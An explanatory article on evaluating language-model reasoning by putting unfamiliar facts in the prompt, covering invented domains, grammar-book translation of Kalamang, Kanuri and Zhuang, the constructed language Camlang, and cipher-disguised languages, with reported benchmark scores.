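# Testing AI reasoning by supplying unfamiliar knowledge in the prompt

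## Giving a model the facts to see how it reasons

During training, a large language model stores much of the information from a very large body of text in its weights, the numbers that determine its output. Researchers call what the model can recall from its weights parametric knowledge. The model can also use text in the prompt, such as a contract, a manual or a table of measurements. To measure how well a model reasons, testers have to separate these two sources. One way is to write a test about a subject absent from the model's training text and put every fact the test needs into the prompt.

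The subject may be an invented domain, such as the law of a fictional country, or an obscure domain, which is a real subject with so little written about it that testers presume models have not learned it. One obscure domain is Kalamang, a language of New Guinea with almost no presence on the web.

### Why an ordinary science question is not enough

*IsoSci* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026), a collection of paired science problems, includes a typical exercise, which is to find the pressure of two moles of an ideal gas that occupy 49.2 litres at 300 kelvin. A student recalls the gas law, PV = nRT, and the constant R = 0.0821, then computes 2.0 × 0.0821 × 300 / 49.2, which is almost exactly 1 atmosphere. When a model takes the test, the mark for a correct answer doesn't show whether it reasoned like the student or had met the problem in training, and the mark for a wrong answer doesn't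 show whether it lacked the formula or knew it but made an arithmetic mistake.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) proposes defining reasoning as a search for a connection between question and answer through intermediate steps, where the number of steps depends on the problem. Researchers usually mean something similar by the word. Recall doesn't need this search. One of the paper's examples is a multiple-choice question on the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. The answer is "appeal to ignorance", and someone who has never met the term cannot normally work it out by thinking harder.

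Many tests mix knowledge and reasoning. *Disentangling Reasoning and Knowledge in Medical Large Language Models* (2025) applied an automatic classifier to a range of biomedical benchmarks, and only 32.8% of the questions were classified as mainly testing reasoning.

Contamination, the presence of test content in a model's training data, makes the problem worse because it can turn a reasoning test into a memory test. Deleting exact copies of the questions does not solve this. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) notes that paraphrases, fragments of solutions and records of discussions can remain in the data and still point to the answer. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compared two copies of a small model, one trained on ordinary examples and the other on a mixture that included the full contents of six benchmarks. The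 contaminated copy scored 10.8 points higher on average. Evidence from finished models is less direct. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that six models lost 7.0 points on average on MMLU, a widely used exam-style benchmark, when the questions were reworded, but rewording can also make a question harder.

Making the model write out its working does not separate recall from reasoning either. According to *Thinking to Recall* (2026), step-by-step reasoning improves answers even to simple factual questions that require no steps, partly because the model writes down related facts that help it recall the one it needs. *IsoSci* pairs problems that require the same steps but different facts. The gas problem above, for example, is paired with one about the pH of a weak acid. Of the 69 pairs in which a model's reasoning version solved something that the standard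 version had missed, 63 showed the gain on only one of the two problems, which suggests that the extra reasoning mostly helped the model find the right facts. Abdaljalil and colleagues treat that proportion as an upper bound on the share of gains that come from recall, because better reasoning may also show up only on the harder problem of a pair.

Supplying the facts avoids much of this difficulty, since the model no longer has to recall them. In a closed-book test the model answers without supplied material, while in an open-book test the material is in the prompt, so the model does not have to search for it. The same questions can be used in both. *Watson & Holmes* (2026) describes OpenBookQA, an older science benchmark, as having a collection of facts for the model to draw on. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) uses the benchmark's questions without those facts to measure the knowledge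 stored in a model's parameters.

### Familiar or unfamiliar, closed book or open book

Crossing the two distinctions gives four combinations. Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) measured all four in *SYNTHWORLDS*, using one set of questions. They took connected facts from Wikidata, a public database, and generated two matching sets of documents. One set kept the real names. The other used invented names, so Geoffrey Hinton became Caleb Ardent and Toronto became Metrovale, but kept every relation between them. Each of the 1,200 questions requires facts from several documents, such as "After whom is the city where Ryan Reynolds was born named?" In the open-book condition, the prompt held ten documents, including all those needed to answer the question. The scores below are for GPT-5-mini and measure the word overlap between its answer and the correct one, from 0 to 100.

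| Subject | Closed book | Open book |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar (real names) | 21.6 | 88.1 |
| Unfamiliar (invented names) | 0.2 | 90.1 |

On a closed-book test of a familiar subject, a high score suggests that the model has the answers stored in its weights, or has the facts and can combine them. A low score, such as GPT-5-mini's 21.6, could mean that the model lacks the facts or that it has them but struggles to combine them.

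When a model is given the facts about a familiar subject, a high score is hard to interpret, because the model may have read the answer or remembered it. A low score suggests a problem with reading or reasoning, since the facts were in the prompt. The change in score when the facts are added is often more useful than either score alone. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, gave a small model difficult science questions with short statements of relevant facts, extracted from a stronger model's working. Its accuracy rose from 35.3% to 47.2%. Versions of the small model with extra training in reasoning, but without the statements, reached at most 41.6%. This suggests that missing facts held the model back more than weak reasoning did. However, Li and colleagues acknowledge that the small model may already have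 known the facts, and that the stronger model made the problems easier by picking out the right ones.

When the subject is unfamiliar and the test is closed book, meaning the prompt doesn't supply the facts, the score should be close to zero, or to chance if the questions are multiple choice. A low score means the test is working as intended, but it doesn't measure reasoning, because nobody could answer the questions without the facts. A high score is a warning that the subject may have been familiar after all, the answer options may have contained clues, or domain-general knowledge may have been enough. Domain-general knowledge isn't tied to any particular named thing, so it remains useful in an invented domain. Examples are arithmetic and the fact that hospitals have doctors.

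The design is meant to test a model on an unfamiliar subject with the relevant documents in the prompt. A high score suggests that the model worked from the supplied material. Gu and colleagues point out that a low score is ambiguous, because the chain of steps may be too hard or the model may lack background knowledge that it normally relies on. Their version with real names helps to distinguish between these explanations because it requires the same steps. In their results, invented names did not lower scores once the documents were in the prompt. The smaller model gpt-oss-20b scored 76.7 with invented names and 66.4 with real ones, which they attribute to stored knowledge interfering with its reading of the documents.

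The result depends on the documents being in the prompt. When a retrieval system had to find them in a single search, GPT-5-mini scored 49.8 with real names and 24.4 with invented ones. Search is a separate skill, and when a test includes it, it is hard to tell whether a wrong answer came from failing to find a fact or failing to use it.

### Three assumptions

A high score on an open-book test of an unfamiliar subject is evidence of reasoning only if the model didn't already know the facts, the prompt contains all of them, and the question requires more than finding a sentence in the prompt.

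**The model lacks the facts beforehand.** Suppose a tester invents a board game in which "towers" move in straight lines, "priests" move diagonally and each player tries to trap the other's "regent". A model that has learned chess can answer most questions about this game without using the rules in the prompt, because only the names are new.

Material can also become familiar over time. Gu and colleagues cite MuSiQue, a 2021 benchmark whose questions were meant to require the accompanying text. Llama-3.3-70B, a later model, scores over 26 on the benchmark without that text.

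CL-bench, a collection of 500 long prompts with tasks attached, is a less clear case. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had experts invent material, alter existing material, or choose niche and very recent material. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) later roughly classified 277 of the 500 as public documents and 184 as fictional. A model could have read many of the public ones in training, but there is little sign that this helps. When Dou and colleagues tested a model without the supplied material, it solved fewer than 1% of the tasks. In *Learning to Learn from Context*, the starting model was given the material and still did worse on the public documents (9.0%) than on the fictional ones (17.5%), although the public-document tasks may simply be harder.

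**The prompt contains all the facts.** Suppose a prompt describes a fictional town where the baker opens every third day and the miller every fourth, and asks when both will next open on the same day. If the tester forgets to include the day on which each last opened, the model can answer correctly only by luck, and a wrong answer reflects the omission. "All the facts" here means all the facts particular to the subject. The prompt can take general knowledge, such as how to count, for granted.

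*Identity or Evidence?* (Brilli and Georgila, 2026) tested a realistic version of this problem, in which a model had to predict from a file of mostly genetic evidence whether a drug programme would progress beyond mid-stage trials. When the model could see the names of the gene and the disease, it was right 78.3% of the time. When meaningless codes replaced the names, accuracy fell to 53.1%, barely above the 52.1% that comes from always giving the more common answer. With the names but no file, accuracy was 83.6%. The file evidently did not settle the answer, and a simple statistical model trained on its genetic data did no better than guessing. On a separate set of 96 questions about scientific papers, where the prompt included the decisive passage, accuracy was 99.0% whether or not the names were hidden. The study tested only one family of models. Replacing a name with a code also removes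 meaning that a model might legitimately reason with, so Brilli and Georgila do not claim that the whole drop comes from lost recall.

**Answering the question should require more than finding a sentence in the prompt.** Suppose the prompt contains the line "The Orrin lamp burns green above 40 degrees", and the question is what colour the Orrin lamp burns above 40 degrees. The lamp is invented and the prompt contains every fact needed, but a text search would do nearly as well as the model.

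### Four demands a question can make

Open-book questions differ a good deal in how much they require beyond that. Take the postal tariff of an invented island, in a currency called the pell:

- A letter of up to 50 grams costs 3 pell, and each further 50 grams, or part of 50 grams, adds 2 pell.
- Letters to the northern villages cost double.
- On market days the doubling does not apply to letters of up to 100 grams.

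*Finding a stated fact.* What does a letter of up to 50 grams cost? The answer, 3 pell, is in the text.

*Applying a stated rule.* One question is what a 120-gram letter costs within the south of the island. The text does not contain this price, so the model has to calculate it. After the first 50 grams, 70 grams remain, which count as two further steps, so the total is 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 pell.

One question requires combining several rules: what does it cost to send the same letter to a northern village on a market day? To reach the answer, 14 pell, the model has to work out the basic price, double it, and account for the 100-gram limit on the market-day exception. A model that applies each rule correctly on its own can still fail by overlooking the exception or applying it too broadly.

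*Inferring a rule from data.* The tester now replaces the tariff with five entries from the post office ledger: letters of 20 and 45 grams cost 3 pell, letters of 60 and 100 grams cost 5, and a letter of 110 grams cost 7. The model has to work out the price of a letter of 180 grams. If the price rises by 2 pell at equal steps of weight, the answer is 9. The data do not fully determine the rule, because steps of 50 grams and steps of 52 grams both fit the five entries but give different prices for a letter of 155 grams. Writers of such questions therefore have to check that the data settle the answer they want. The test still assumes that the prompt is complete, but this is harder to ensure when the model has to infer the rule.

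CL-bench has a similar division. Three of its four categories (specialist knowledge, rule systems and procedures) mainly require deduction from the prompt. The fourth, which covers experimental data and simulated environments, requires models to discover patterns. Dou and colleagues tested ten models, of which GPT-5.1 did best. On average, the models solved 17.2% of all tasks but only 11.8% in the fourth category. That category also had the longest prompts, at about 16,700 tokens (word fragments) compared with 10,400 overall, so prompt length, as well as the difficulty of inferring rules, may partly explain the lower score.

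### Why this matters for dangerous capabilities

A closed-book test on a hazardous subject measures what a model can recall, but a person who can supply the relevant papers may not need the model to recall them. This limits what such a test can show about removing hazardous texts from training data, a safeguard that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as effective against some undesired capabilities. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models on data filtered in this way. The models did much worse on closed-book questions about the filtered subject, but still answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. The questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert who had the passage, so the experiment shows that filtered models can find a stated fact, but not whether they can combine rules or infer new ones from unfamiliar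 papers. O'Brien and colleagues also note that when a search tool can find the information, people could use the tool directly, so the model is likely to add little.

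## Learning an obscure real language from its grammar book

A grammar book explains a language's rules and illustrates them with translated sentences. To translate a new sentence, a reader has to work out which rules apply and use them together, which takes more than finding a stated fact.

In 2024, Garrett Tanzer and colleagues published Machine Translation from One Book, which tests whether models can learn to translate Kalamang from a grammar book. About 130 people speak the language, mostly on the Karas Islands off West Papua, and the linguist Eline Visser published its first grammar in 2022. The tester puts the grammar in the prompt, sometimes with a word list and extra translated sentences, and asks the model to translate short sentences to or from Kalamang. *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025) gives the early scores, out of 100,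 for translating English into Kalamang. Tanzer and colleagues reached 45.8 with models that could not take in the whole book. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could, later reached 59.1, and a linguist scored 57.0 on the same task.

These figures suggest that the model learned the language from its grammar. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) checked this in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* by testing the parts of the book separately. They used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper model from the same 2024 family.

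### The book and the score

The Kalamang grammar is a 500-page description for linguists, not a course for learners. It contains more than 1,000 example sentences. Each comes with a translation and a gloss, which is a line giving the meaning or grammatical function of every part of the sentence. The example that means "The dog has bitten the fish" looks like this:

| bal | se | sor=at | koraru |
|---|---|---|---|
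| dog | IAM | fish=OBJ | bite |

IAM marks something that has already happened, and OBJ marks the object of the verb. Between the examples, the book explains in prose how the language works, for instance that *lenget* ("villager") comes from *leng* ("village") and becomes *lenget=at* at the end of an object.

Aycock and colleagues scored the translations with chrF++, which gives a score from 0 to 100 based on the short runs of characters, single words and pairs of neighbouring words that a model's translation shares with a reference translation. A word with the right stem and the wrong ending earns partial credit. The measure is better at detecting wrong words than wrong grammar. If the reference is "The dog has bitten the fish", the translation "The fish has bitten the dog" earns well over half the points because all its words are right. The early results above use the older chrF, which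 counts only characters and is less sensitive to word order, so they aren't directly comparable with the scores below.

### Examples and explanations

Aycock and colleagues separated the book's translated examples and word pairs (about 18,000 words) from its explanations (about 81,000 words). They then asked Gemini to translate 100 sentences with different parts of the material in the prompt. For the last row of the table, they also extracted the glossed examples and formatted them uniformly, labelling each line as Kalamang, gloss or English.

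| Supplied material | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Word list | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| The book's explanations | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| The book's examples | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Glossed examples, uniform layout | 33.7 | 32.8 |

The grammar book's examples alone worked as well as the whole book for translating Kalamang into English. The whole book did better for translating into Kalamang, but the examples alone produced about 85% of the whole book's improvement over an empty prompt.

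The explanations alone also raised the scores, but not necessarily by teaching grammar, because they also supply vocabulary. They translate many Kalamang words, such as *lenget*, and contain 35% of the different Kalamang words in the reference translations, compared with 41% for the examples.

Much of the score seems to depend on having the right words. For translation into Kalamang, the word list, which has no sentences or grammar, scored within two points of the book's examples. The best short prompt gave the model the five example sentences most similar to each word it had to translate. This prompt scored 38.9 for translation into Kalamang, higher than the whole book, at less than 1% of the book's length.

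Aycock and colleagues also trained NLLB, a small translation model, on the book's example sentences. NLLB only translates and cannot follow a written explanation, yet it scored 34.2 when translating into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini with the whole book. A system can therefore reach that score without being given any stated grammar rules. When translating from Kalamang, NLLB scored 28.6, well below Gemini.

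### How much the explanations add

Aycock and colleagues estimate that the explanations add 0.7 points for translation into Kalamang, the difference between the whole book (34.4) and the glossed examples in the uniform layout (33.7). But that comparison both removes the explanations and tidies the examples. The tidying seems to matter, since much the same examples scored only 30.8 as they appear in the book. An ablation, which removes one part of the supplied material and leaves the rest alone, would compare the whole book with the book's own examples, a difference of 3.6 points.

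The gain of 3.6 points is harder to dismiss than the gain of 0.7. Aycock and colleagues cite earlier research which found that two systems must differ by about 3 points on chrF before more than 90% of people agree that one is better. The larger gain is slightly above that threshold and the smaller one is far below it, although the research used chrF, not chrF++.

Aycock and colleagues attribute the 3.6 points to vocabulary. With the explanations included, the prompt contains 45.7% of the Kalamang words in the reference translations, up from 41.4%. Across 17 settings, this percentage accounts for 84% of the variation in the scores. The close fit is less surprising because chrF++ rewards the right words whatever their order. A straight line through the published figures rises by about 0.37 points for each extra percentage point of vocabulary, so the added words would explain about 1.6 of the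 3.6 points. The remaining 2 points are within the ordinary scatter around the line, so they could be noise or a small benefit from the grammar.

The claim that Gemini reasoned from stated grammar therefore has little support. Most of the improvement appeared without explanations in the prompt, and the explanations added nothing to translation into English. However, the experiment doesn't show that they added nothing to translation into Kalamang, although the figure of 0.7 might suggest it.

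This also doesn't show that grammatical information is useless for translation, because the glosses contain some. When Aycock and colleagues removed the glosses from the uniformly laid out examples, the score for translating into Kalamang fell from 33.7 to 26.6. But glosses also match Kalamang words to English ones, so the model may have used them mainly as a dictionary.

### Tasks that test grammar more directly

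Translation may be a poor way to detect grammatical knowledge, so Aycock and colleagues tried two other tasks. In one, Gemini had to tell a genuine Kalamang sentence from a copy with two words swapped or all its words shuffled. Guessing would score 50%, and Gemini scored at least 99% on English sentences. Given only the book's examples, it did at least as well on Kalamang as when given the whole book, and up to 5 percentage points better. When the words were shuffled, it scored up to 18 points higher with the examples than with the explanations.

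Combining the examples with a list of typological features worked best. These features are standard descriptions of how a language works, such as Kalamang having no definite article. The combination beat the examples alone by up to 3 points and the whole book by up to 8. None of the researchers speaks Kalamang, so they could not confirm that every altered sentence was wrong.

In the other task, the model had to write the gloss for a Kalamang sentence, given its English translation and the boundaries between its parts. It labelled 21.0% of the parts correctly with the explanations, 40.1% with the whole book, 45.4% with the examples and 46.1% with the examples and the feature list. The best specialised system that Aycock and colleagues trained for comparison reached 45.2%.

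Aycock and colleagues conclude that models can use grammatical information if it is in a suitable form and the task calls for it. The direction of the results supports them, but the margins are small. The feature list raised the glossing score by 0.7 percentage points on a test of only 97 sentences, and the share of whole words glossed correctly fell from 42.1% to 40.9%. Adding the book's prose to the examples had a larger effect, lowering the glossing score by more than 5 points, even though the prose explains the labels that the model had to write.

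### Small tests and human comparisons

The original Kalamang test has 50 short, easy sentences in each direction. Aycock and colleagues combined them into one set of 100, which is still small because translation tests usually have at least 500 to 1,000 sentences. To see how easy the sentences were, they used Google Translate to produce versions in Dutch, German, French and Spanish. Gemini scored far above 50 on these well-documented languages, while every Kalamang result was below 50. The Kalamang sentences had been online since 2020, but Gemini's very low score with an empty prompt suggests that it had learned little from them.

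Aycock and colleagues also criticise the comparison with a human. The linguist could learn from the test sentences while working through them, which a model can't do when it receives each sentence separately. In Google's later evaluation, the same person, who was not fluent in Kalamang, rated both the model's translations and their own. Both problems weaken the finding that Gemini 1.5 Pro matched a human.

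Shaw and colleagues ran a new comparison between a model and a human using Kanuri, a language of Nigeria and its neighbours with nearly 10 million speakers but little digital text. They scanned a 373-page grammar, corrected the text by hand, and tested GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, on translation. In one condition, the model received a dictionary and the whole grammar. In another, it received the dictionary and about 2,000 example sentences from the grammar, without the explanations. A linguist with no significant knowledge of Kanuri translated 102 of the same test sentences using the dictionary and the grammar. He looked up the words, found the relevant sections through the table of contents, and applied the endings and word order they described.

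On general sentences, GPT-4.1 scored 10.4 on chrF++ with nothing supplied, 13.7 with the whole grammar and 15.0 with the examples. The linguist scored 16.0. On sentences about health and humanitarian aid, which the linguist did not translate, the model scored 12.2, 18.4 and 19.5. Shaw and colleagues had expected the explanations to help more on these sentences, because the grammar's examples cover their vocabulary less well, but found no such benefit.

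People also compared the translations with those of native speakers. To judge accuracy, native speakers translated the Kanuri back into English, and an English speaker chose the version closer in meaning to the original. On a scale where 100 would mean indistinguishable from native speakers' translations, translations of the general sentences scored 21 for the model with the whole grammar, 29 for the model with the examples and 27 for the linguist. Native speakers also chose the more natural translations, which gave scores of 9, 15 and 12 in the same order. Most differences between the two versions of the prompt are within one standard deviation, so the evidence that the explanations do harm is weak.

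The linguist's result matters more for the question of reasoning, because it suggests the books may not contain enough information for the task. Only one linguist took part, though, and Shaw and colleagues point out that a model matching him may still be missing things it could learn from the grammar.

They also repeated the Kalamang test with GPT-4.1. It scored 16.1 without any reference material, 40.5 with the grammar, 54.2 with translated sentences and 55.1 with both. These scores are much higher than those of Gemini 1.5 Flash, but adding the grammar to the translated sentences again changed the score by less than one point, and each score has a standard deviation of about 3.

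### Grammar books for sixteen languages

The value of a grammar may depend on how well the model already knows the language. In *Back to School*, Hus and Anastasopoulos (2024) tested GPT-4-turbo on 16 languages, from Ilokano and Guarani to Natugu, which has almost no online presence. They compared a prompt with no reference material to one with dictionary entries, one with dictionary entries and translated sentences, and one with both of these and a grammar book.

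For translation from English, dictionary entries and sentences gave the best score in 12 languages, and adding the grammar was best in only three. For translation into English, the full set and the empty prompt were each best in six languages. The languages where the empty prompt was best were generally those with the most translated text available elsewhere, which the model had probably learned from in training. Aycock and colleagues found something similar with Guarani, where the whole grammar lowered Gemini's score for translation from English from 26.6 to 22.2.

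The grammar made the largest difference for languages that the model barely knew. When GPT-4-turbo translated into English, adding the grammar raised its score from 9.9 to 23.7 for Natugu and from 27.6 to 34.8 for Kalamang. But when it translated from English into Kalamang, adding the grammar lowered its score from 41.9 to 37.3.

These gains do not show that the model used the grammar rules, because Hus and Anastasopoulos added whole books, which contain words and translated examples as well as explanations. The translated sentences in the other prompts came mostly from separate collections, so adding a grammar book also gave the model new examples.

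### Failing to find a rule and failing to apply it

A model that gains little from a long grammar book may fail to find the passage it needs, or it may find the passage but fail to use it. Testers can separate these problems by giving the model the relevant passage directly.

Court and Elsner (2024), in *Shortcomings of LLMs for Low-Resource Translation*, did this with Southern Quechua, a language of the Andes. They asked four models to translate 50 sentences into Spanish. For each sentence, software selected short grammar passages, or the meanings of words and word parts, to include in the prompt. They then corrected the selections by hand, removing irrelevant entries and adding missing ones. They scored the translations with BLEURT, an automatic quality metric, and the results ranged from about 0.15 to 0.66.

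Choosing the word meanings by hand helped every model and raised GPT-3.5's score from 0.44 to 0.56. Choosing the grammar passages by hand made almost no difference. GPT-3.5's score went from 0.23 to 0.24, and two of the four models got slightly worse. The models seem to have failed to apply the rules, since the right passages were in the prompt.

But there are other explanations. GPT-4o already knew a good deal of Quechua and got the best score in the study, 0.66, with nothing supplied, so it had less to gain. GPT-3.5 knew little, and a rule about endings is of limited use to a model that doesn't know what the words mean. When Court and Elsner supplied word meanings, they also labeled the grammatical function of each ending, which may have made the grammar passages redundant.

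*Read it in Two Steps* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that avoids most of these problems. It uses Zhuang, a language of southern China that the tested models hardly understood. The test contains 109 separate grammar rules and 608 short phrases and sentences, each matched with the single rule it requires. Every prompt includes the meanings of the words. One rule is that an adjective follows its noun, so "yellow hair" is *byoem henj*, literally "hair yellow". The table gives the chrF++ scores of Qwen-2.5-72B, an open model from 2024.

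| Supplied along with the word meanings | Zhuang to Chinese | Chinese to Zhuang |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 28.3 | 49.1 |
| All 109 rules | 42.6 | 64.2 |
| Only the required rule | 50.5 | 78.7 |
| Only the required rule, rewritten as code | 61.1 | 86.7 |

When the prompt included the required rule, the model improved by more than 20 points in each direction. A rule picked at random made almost no difference, so the gain came from the content of the rule. This is much better evidence than the Kalamang scores that a model can apply grammar rules it is given.

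Comparing the second and third rows shows that having to find the rule lowers the score by about 8 points in one direction and 14 in the other. The full set of rules is only about 4,000 tokens long, a small fraction of the length of the Kalamang grammar. Even so, when Zhang and colleagues asked the model to list the rules a sentence needed, it included the right one only about half the time. When they showed it one rule at a time and asked whether that rule was relevant, it recognised the right one in 89% of cases from Zhuang and 85% from Chinese. Part of that improvement came from selecting more rules, about four per sentence instead of about two.

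The model also had trouble applying hard rules, failing on many sentences even when it had the right rule and all the words. Zhang and colleagues graded the rules by the number of operations they involve, such as adding an ending or moving a word, and by how far Zhuang differs from Chinese. When the model translated from Zhuang to Chinese, giving it the required rule raised its score from 29.5 to 65.6 on easy rules but only from 24.2 to 34.6 on hard ones.

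Rewriting the rules as code helped with both problems. GPT-4o turned each rule into a short function with a comment that listed the steps. For the rule about adjectives, the function identifies the adjective and the noun and puts the noun first. The translating model reads the code in place of the prose, without running it. On hard rules, the score for translating from Zhuang rose from 34.6 to 48.6. Zhang and colleagues credit the structure of code, which suits sequences of operations and conditions. But GPT-4o, a stronger model than the translating one, had also spelled out how to carry out each rule, which may explain part of the gain.

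Examples helped in this test too. Two translated examples of the same rule, without the rule itself, gave scores of 61.3 for translation from Zhuang and 80.1 for translation into it, both higher than with the rule in prose alone. Providing the rule and the examples together raised the scores to 68.0 and 91.0, so here the explanation clearly added something the examples had not.

Zhang and colleagues also tested Qwen on Kalamang. When the prompt already included word meanings, adding the relevant passage of Visser's grammar raised the score from 34.6 to 39.2 for translation into English and from 63.8 to 67.3 for translation into Kalamang. A random passage again had almost no effect. The improvement is much smaller than with Zhuang, probably because most of the Kalamang sentences need several rules and the model received the passage for only one. Still, it suggests that what Aycock and colleagues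 observed was partly a failure to find the right explanation in a very long prompt.

### Evidence from 2026

The models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and most from 2024, so the scores show only what those models could do. In April 2026, the review *Speaking of Language* reported that researchers still doubted whether current models could truly understand and use a reference grammar, but the main studies it cites for that doubt are from 2025.

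A newer experiment with small models suggests the same conclusion. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) trained models of 3 and 4 billion parameters to make better use of linguistic material in the prompt. The models practised on languages other than Kalamang and received a reward based on the chrF score of each translation. With the same kinds of material in the prompt, the training raised the larger model's score from English to Kalamang from 25.6 to 34.6. Models can evidently get better at using reference material and apply that skill to a new language.

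Šnajdr and colleagues then trained and tested further copies of the larger model, each with one kind of material missing. The score fell only slightly, to 33.2, without the grammar passages, but it fell to 27.3 without the translated sentences and 26.3 without the dictionary entries. They suggest that the model may be unable to extract useful information from the grammar. But the prompts may not have contained the right rule, because software picked two passages for each prompt by matching sequences of text, and a passage that resembles a sentence need not explain the rule behind it.

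## Learning a language invented for the test

A tester who uses an obscure real language can only presume that models have not learned it. Visser's Kalamang grammar is freely available online, so any recent model may have been trained on it. A constructed language, whose vocabulary and grammar someone has invented, avoids this problem as long as its designer keeps it private.

Inventing a language also lets the designer separately control how complicated the grammar is and how closely the words resemble those of real languages. The designer decides what counts as correct, so nobody has to find a speaker to check the answers. If the test leaks, the designer can replace it with a new version that has different words.

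### Camlang

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Gold Medals in an Empty Room*, built a language called Camlang for this purpose. Every feature of its grammar exists in some real language, but they know of no language that combines them all. Its vowel harmony, in which the vowels of an ending change to match the word it attaches to, comes from Turkic languages. Its consonant mutation, in which a consonant changes when certain small words or endings join the word, comes from Celtic languages. The researchers avoided rules that no human language has, because a model's failure to learn such a rule would be weak evidence of how well it can learn a language.

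A linguistics student at Cambridge led the design, with help from three others at Cambridge and Oxford. Four students independently translated the same 207 English sentences over three rounds to find gaps in the grammar. They revised the grammar where their translations differed because a rule was missing or unclear. The final grammar book contains 453 sentences, and the dictionary has 1,511 entries. Liu and colleagues have not released either in full, to keep them out of training data.

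Words in Camlang sentences often look different from their dictionary entries. For example, the word *lichéwcymyśür* means "when you are answering". It has seven parts, and the sound rules have changed the spelling of all of them. A reader has to undo those changes before looking anything up.

The test questions come from CommonsenseQA, an English multiple-choice benchmark about everyday situations. Liu and colleagues picked 50 questions at random, removed the ambiguous ones and replaced some words the dictionary lacked, so that a question about a weasel became one about a cat. They translated the remaining 47 into Camlang. Each question has six options, including "none of the above", so guessing would score 16.7%. One question is *nosṇa müś ńer. meni myvá ghöt?*, which means "A child wants to survive. What does he need to do?" The right answer is *e ghöt*, "he needs to eat", and the wrong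 ones include studying, falling down and playing.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the prompt contained the whole grammar book and dictionary. The models answered the English questions with neither in the prompt.

| | Camlang | English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46.8 | 95.7 |
| o3 | 46.8 | 97.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 40.4 | 85.1 |
| GPT-4o | 21.3 | 89.4 |
| Human learner | 87.2 | 91.5 |

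The models clearly had the everyday knowledge the questions require, so the language must have caused most of the drop. GPT-4o, the only one of the four not designed for step-by-step reasoning, scored slightly above chance.

Liu and colleagues also gave the OpenAI models the two books as files to search. This didn't help any of the models, and o3's score fell to 27.7%. The researchers suggest that searches failed because the dictionary lists words in their basic forms, while the questions use changed forms. To look up *ghöt*, a model first has to work out that it comes from *xöt*, "need".

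### The human learner

Only one person took the test, a first-year linguistics undergraduate at Oxford. The student spent about 11 minutes per question and answered 41 of the 47 Camlang questions correctly, compared with 22 for GPT-5.

If one person can answer the questions correctly from the grammar book and dictionary, those books contain the information required. The Kanuri study did not establish whether its books did.

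But one person's score cannot show how well people in general would do. Linguistics students learn to analyse unfamiliar grammar, so most people would probably find Camlang harder. The student, like the linguist in the Kalamang test, could also learn from one question to the next. With only 47 questions, luck could have moved GPT-5's score by more than 10 percentage points in either direction, though that is far less than the 40-point gap. Liu and colleagues describe their results as preliminary.

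### Grammar or matching words

A correct answer in Camlang doesn't prove that a model used the grammar. A reader could guess the answer to the question about the child after looking up only *müś* ("live") and *e* ("eat"). GPT-4o answered this question correctly even though its search had found almost none of the words. It explained that *e ghöt* seemed "a simple and direct match".

To find out how often this happened, Liu and colleagues read the explanations for all the correct answers, including the student's. They checked how each explanation interpreted the question's grammatical structure and meaning, and the meaning of the options. The table shows how many of the 47 questions met increasingly strict standards.

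| | Correct answer | Meanings free of errors | Structure also correct and complete | Everything correct and complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 22 | 14 | 9 | 0 |
| o3 | 22 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Human learner | 41 | 32 | 28 | 26 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that most of the models' correct answers came from matching words. This conclusion is convincing for GPT-4o, whose explanations were wrong throughout. It is plausible for o3, which interpreted the question correctly in 16 of its 22 correct answers but identified the structure without errors in only nine.

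The evidence is weaker for GPT-5. It made no errors about the structure in 15 of its 22 correct answers, although five of those analyses were incomplete. It scored zero on the strictest standard because it never fully explained the meaning of every option. It may simply have written less than the student, since Liu and colleagues asked the student to explain each choice, while explanations were optional for the models.

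A more direct test would be to give a model the dictionary without the grammar book. If its score stayed the same, the grammar book could not have contributed much. Liu and colleagues don't report such a test.

### Languages made with a cipher

Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2025) did make this comparison in *Explicit Learning and the LLM in Machine Translation*. They invented languages much more quickly, by disguising French and Latin words with a cipher.

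The cipher has to hide the words but preserve the patterns in them. A modern cipher would scramble the text so thoroughly that the singular and plural of a noun would no longer look related. Simply swapping each letter for another is too weak, because language models can often read the result. Marmonier and colleagues therefore replaced some letters with a single letter and others with a consonant and a vowel. They used a different random key for each of their 1,400 test items, so each item is in effect in its own language.

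For an invented example that works the same way, suppose the key turns *a* into *do*, *c* into *k*, *e* into *i*, *h* into *r*, *l* into *bo*, *u* into *z*, *v* into *p* and *x* into *a*, with similar replacements for the other letters.

| English | French, which the model does not see | Ciphered |
|---|---|---|
| horse | cheval | kripdobo |
| the canal | le canal | boi kdofdobo |
| the canals | les canaux | boie kdofdoza |
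| She likes the horses | Elle aime les chevaux | iboboi dotugi boie kripdoza |

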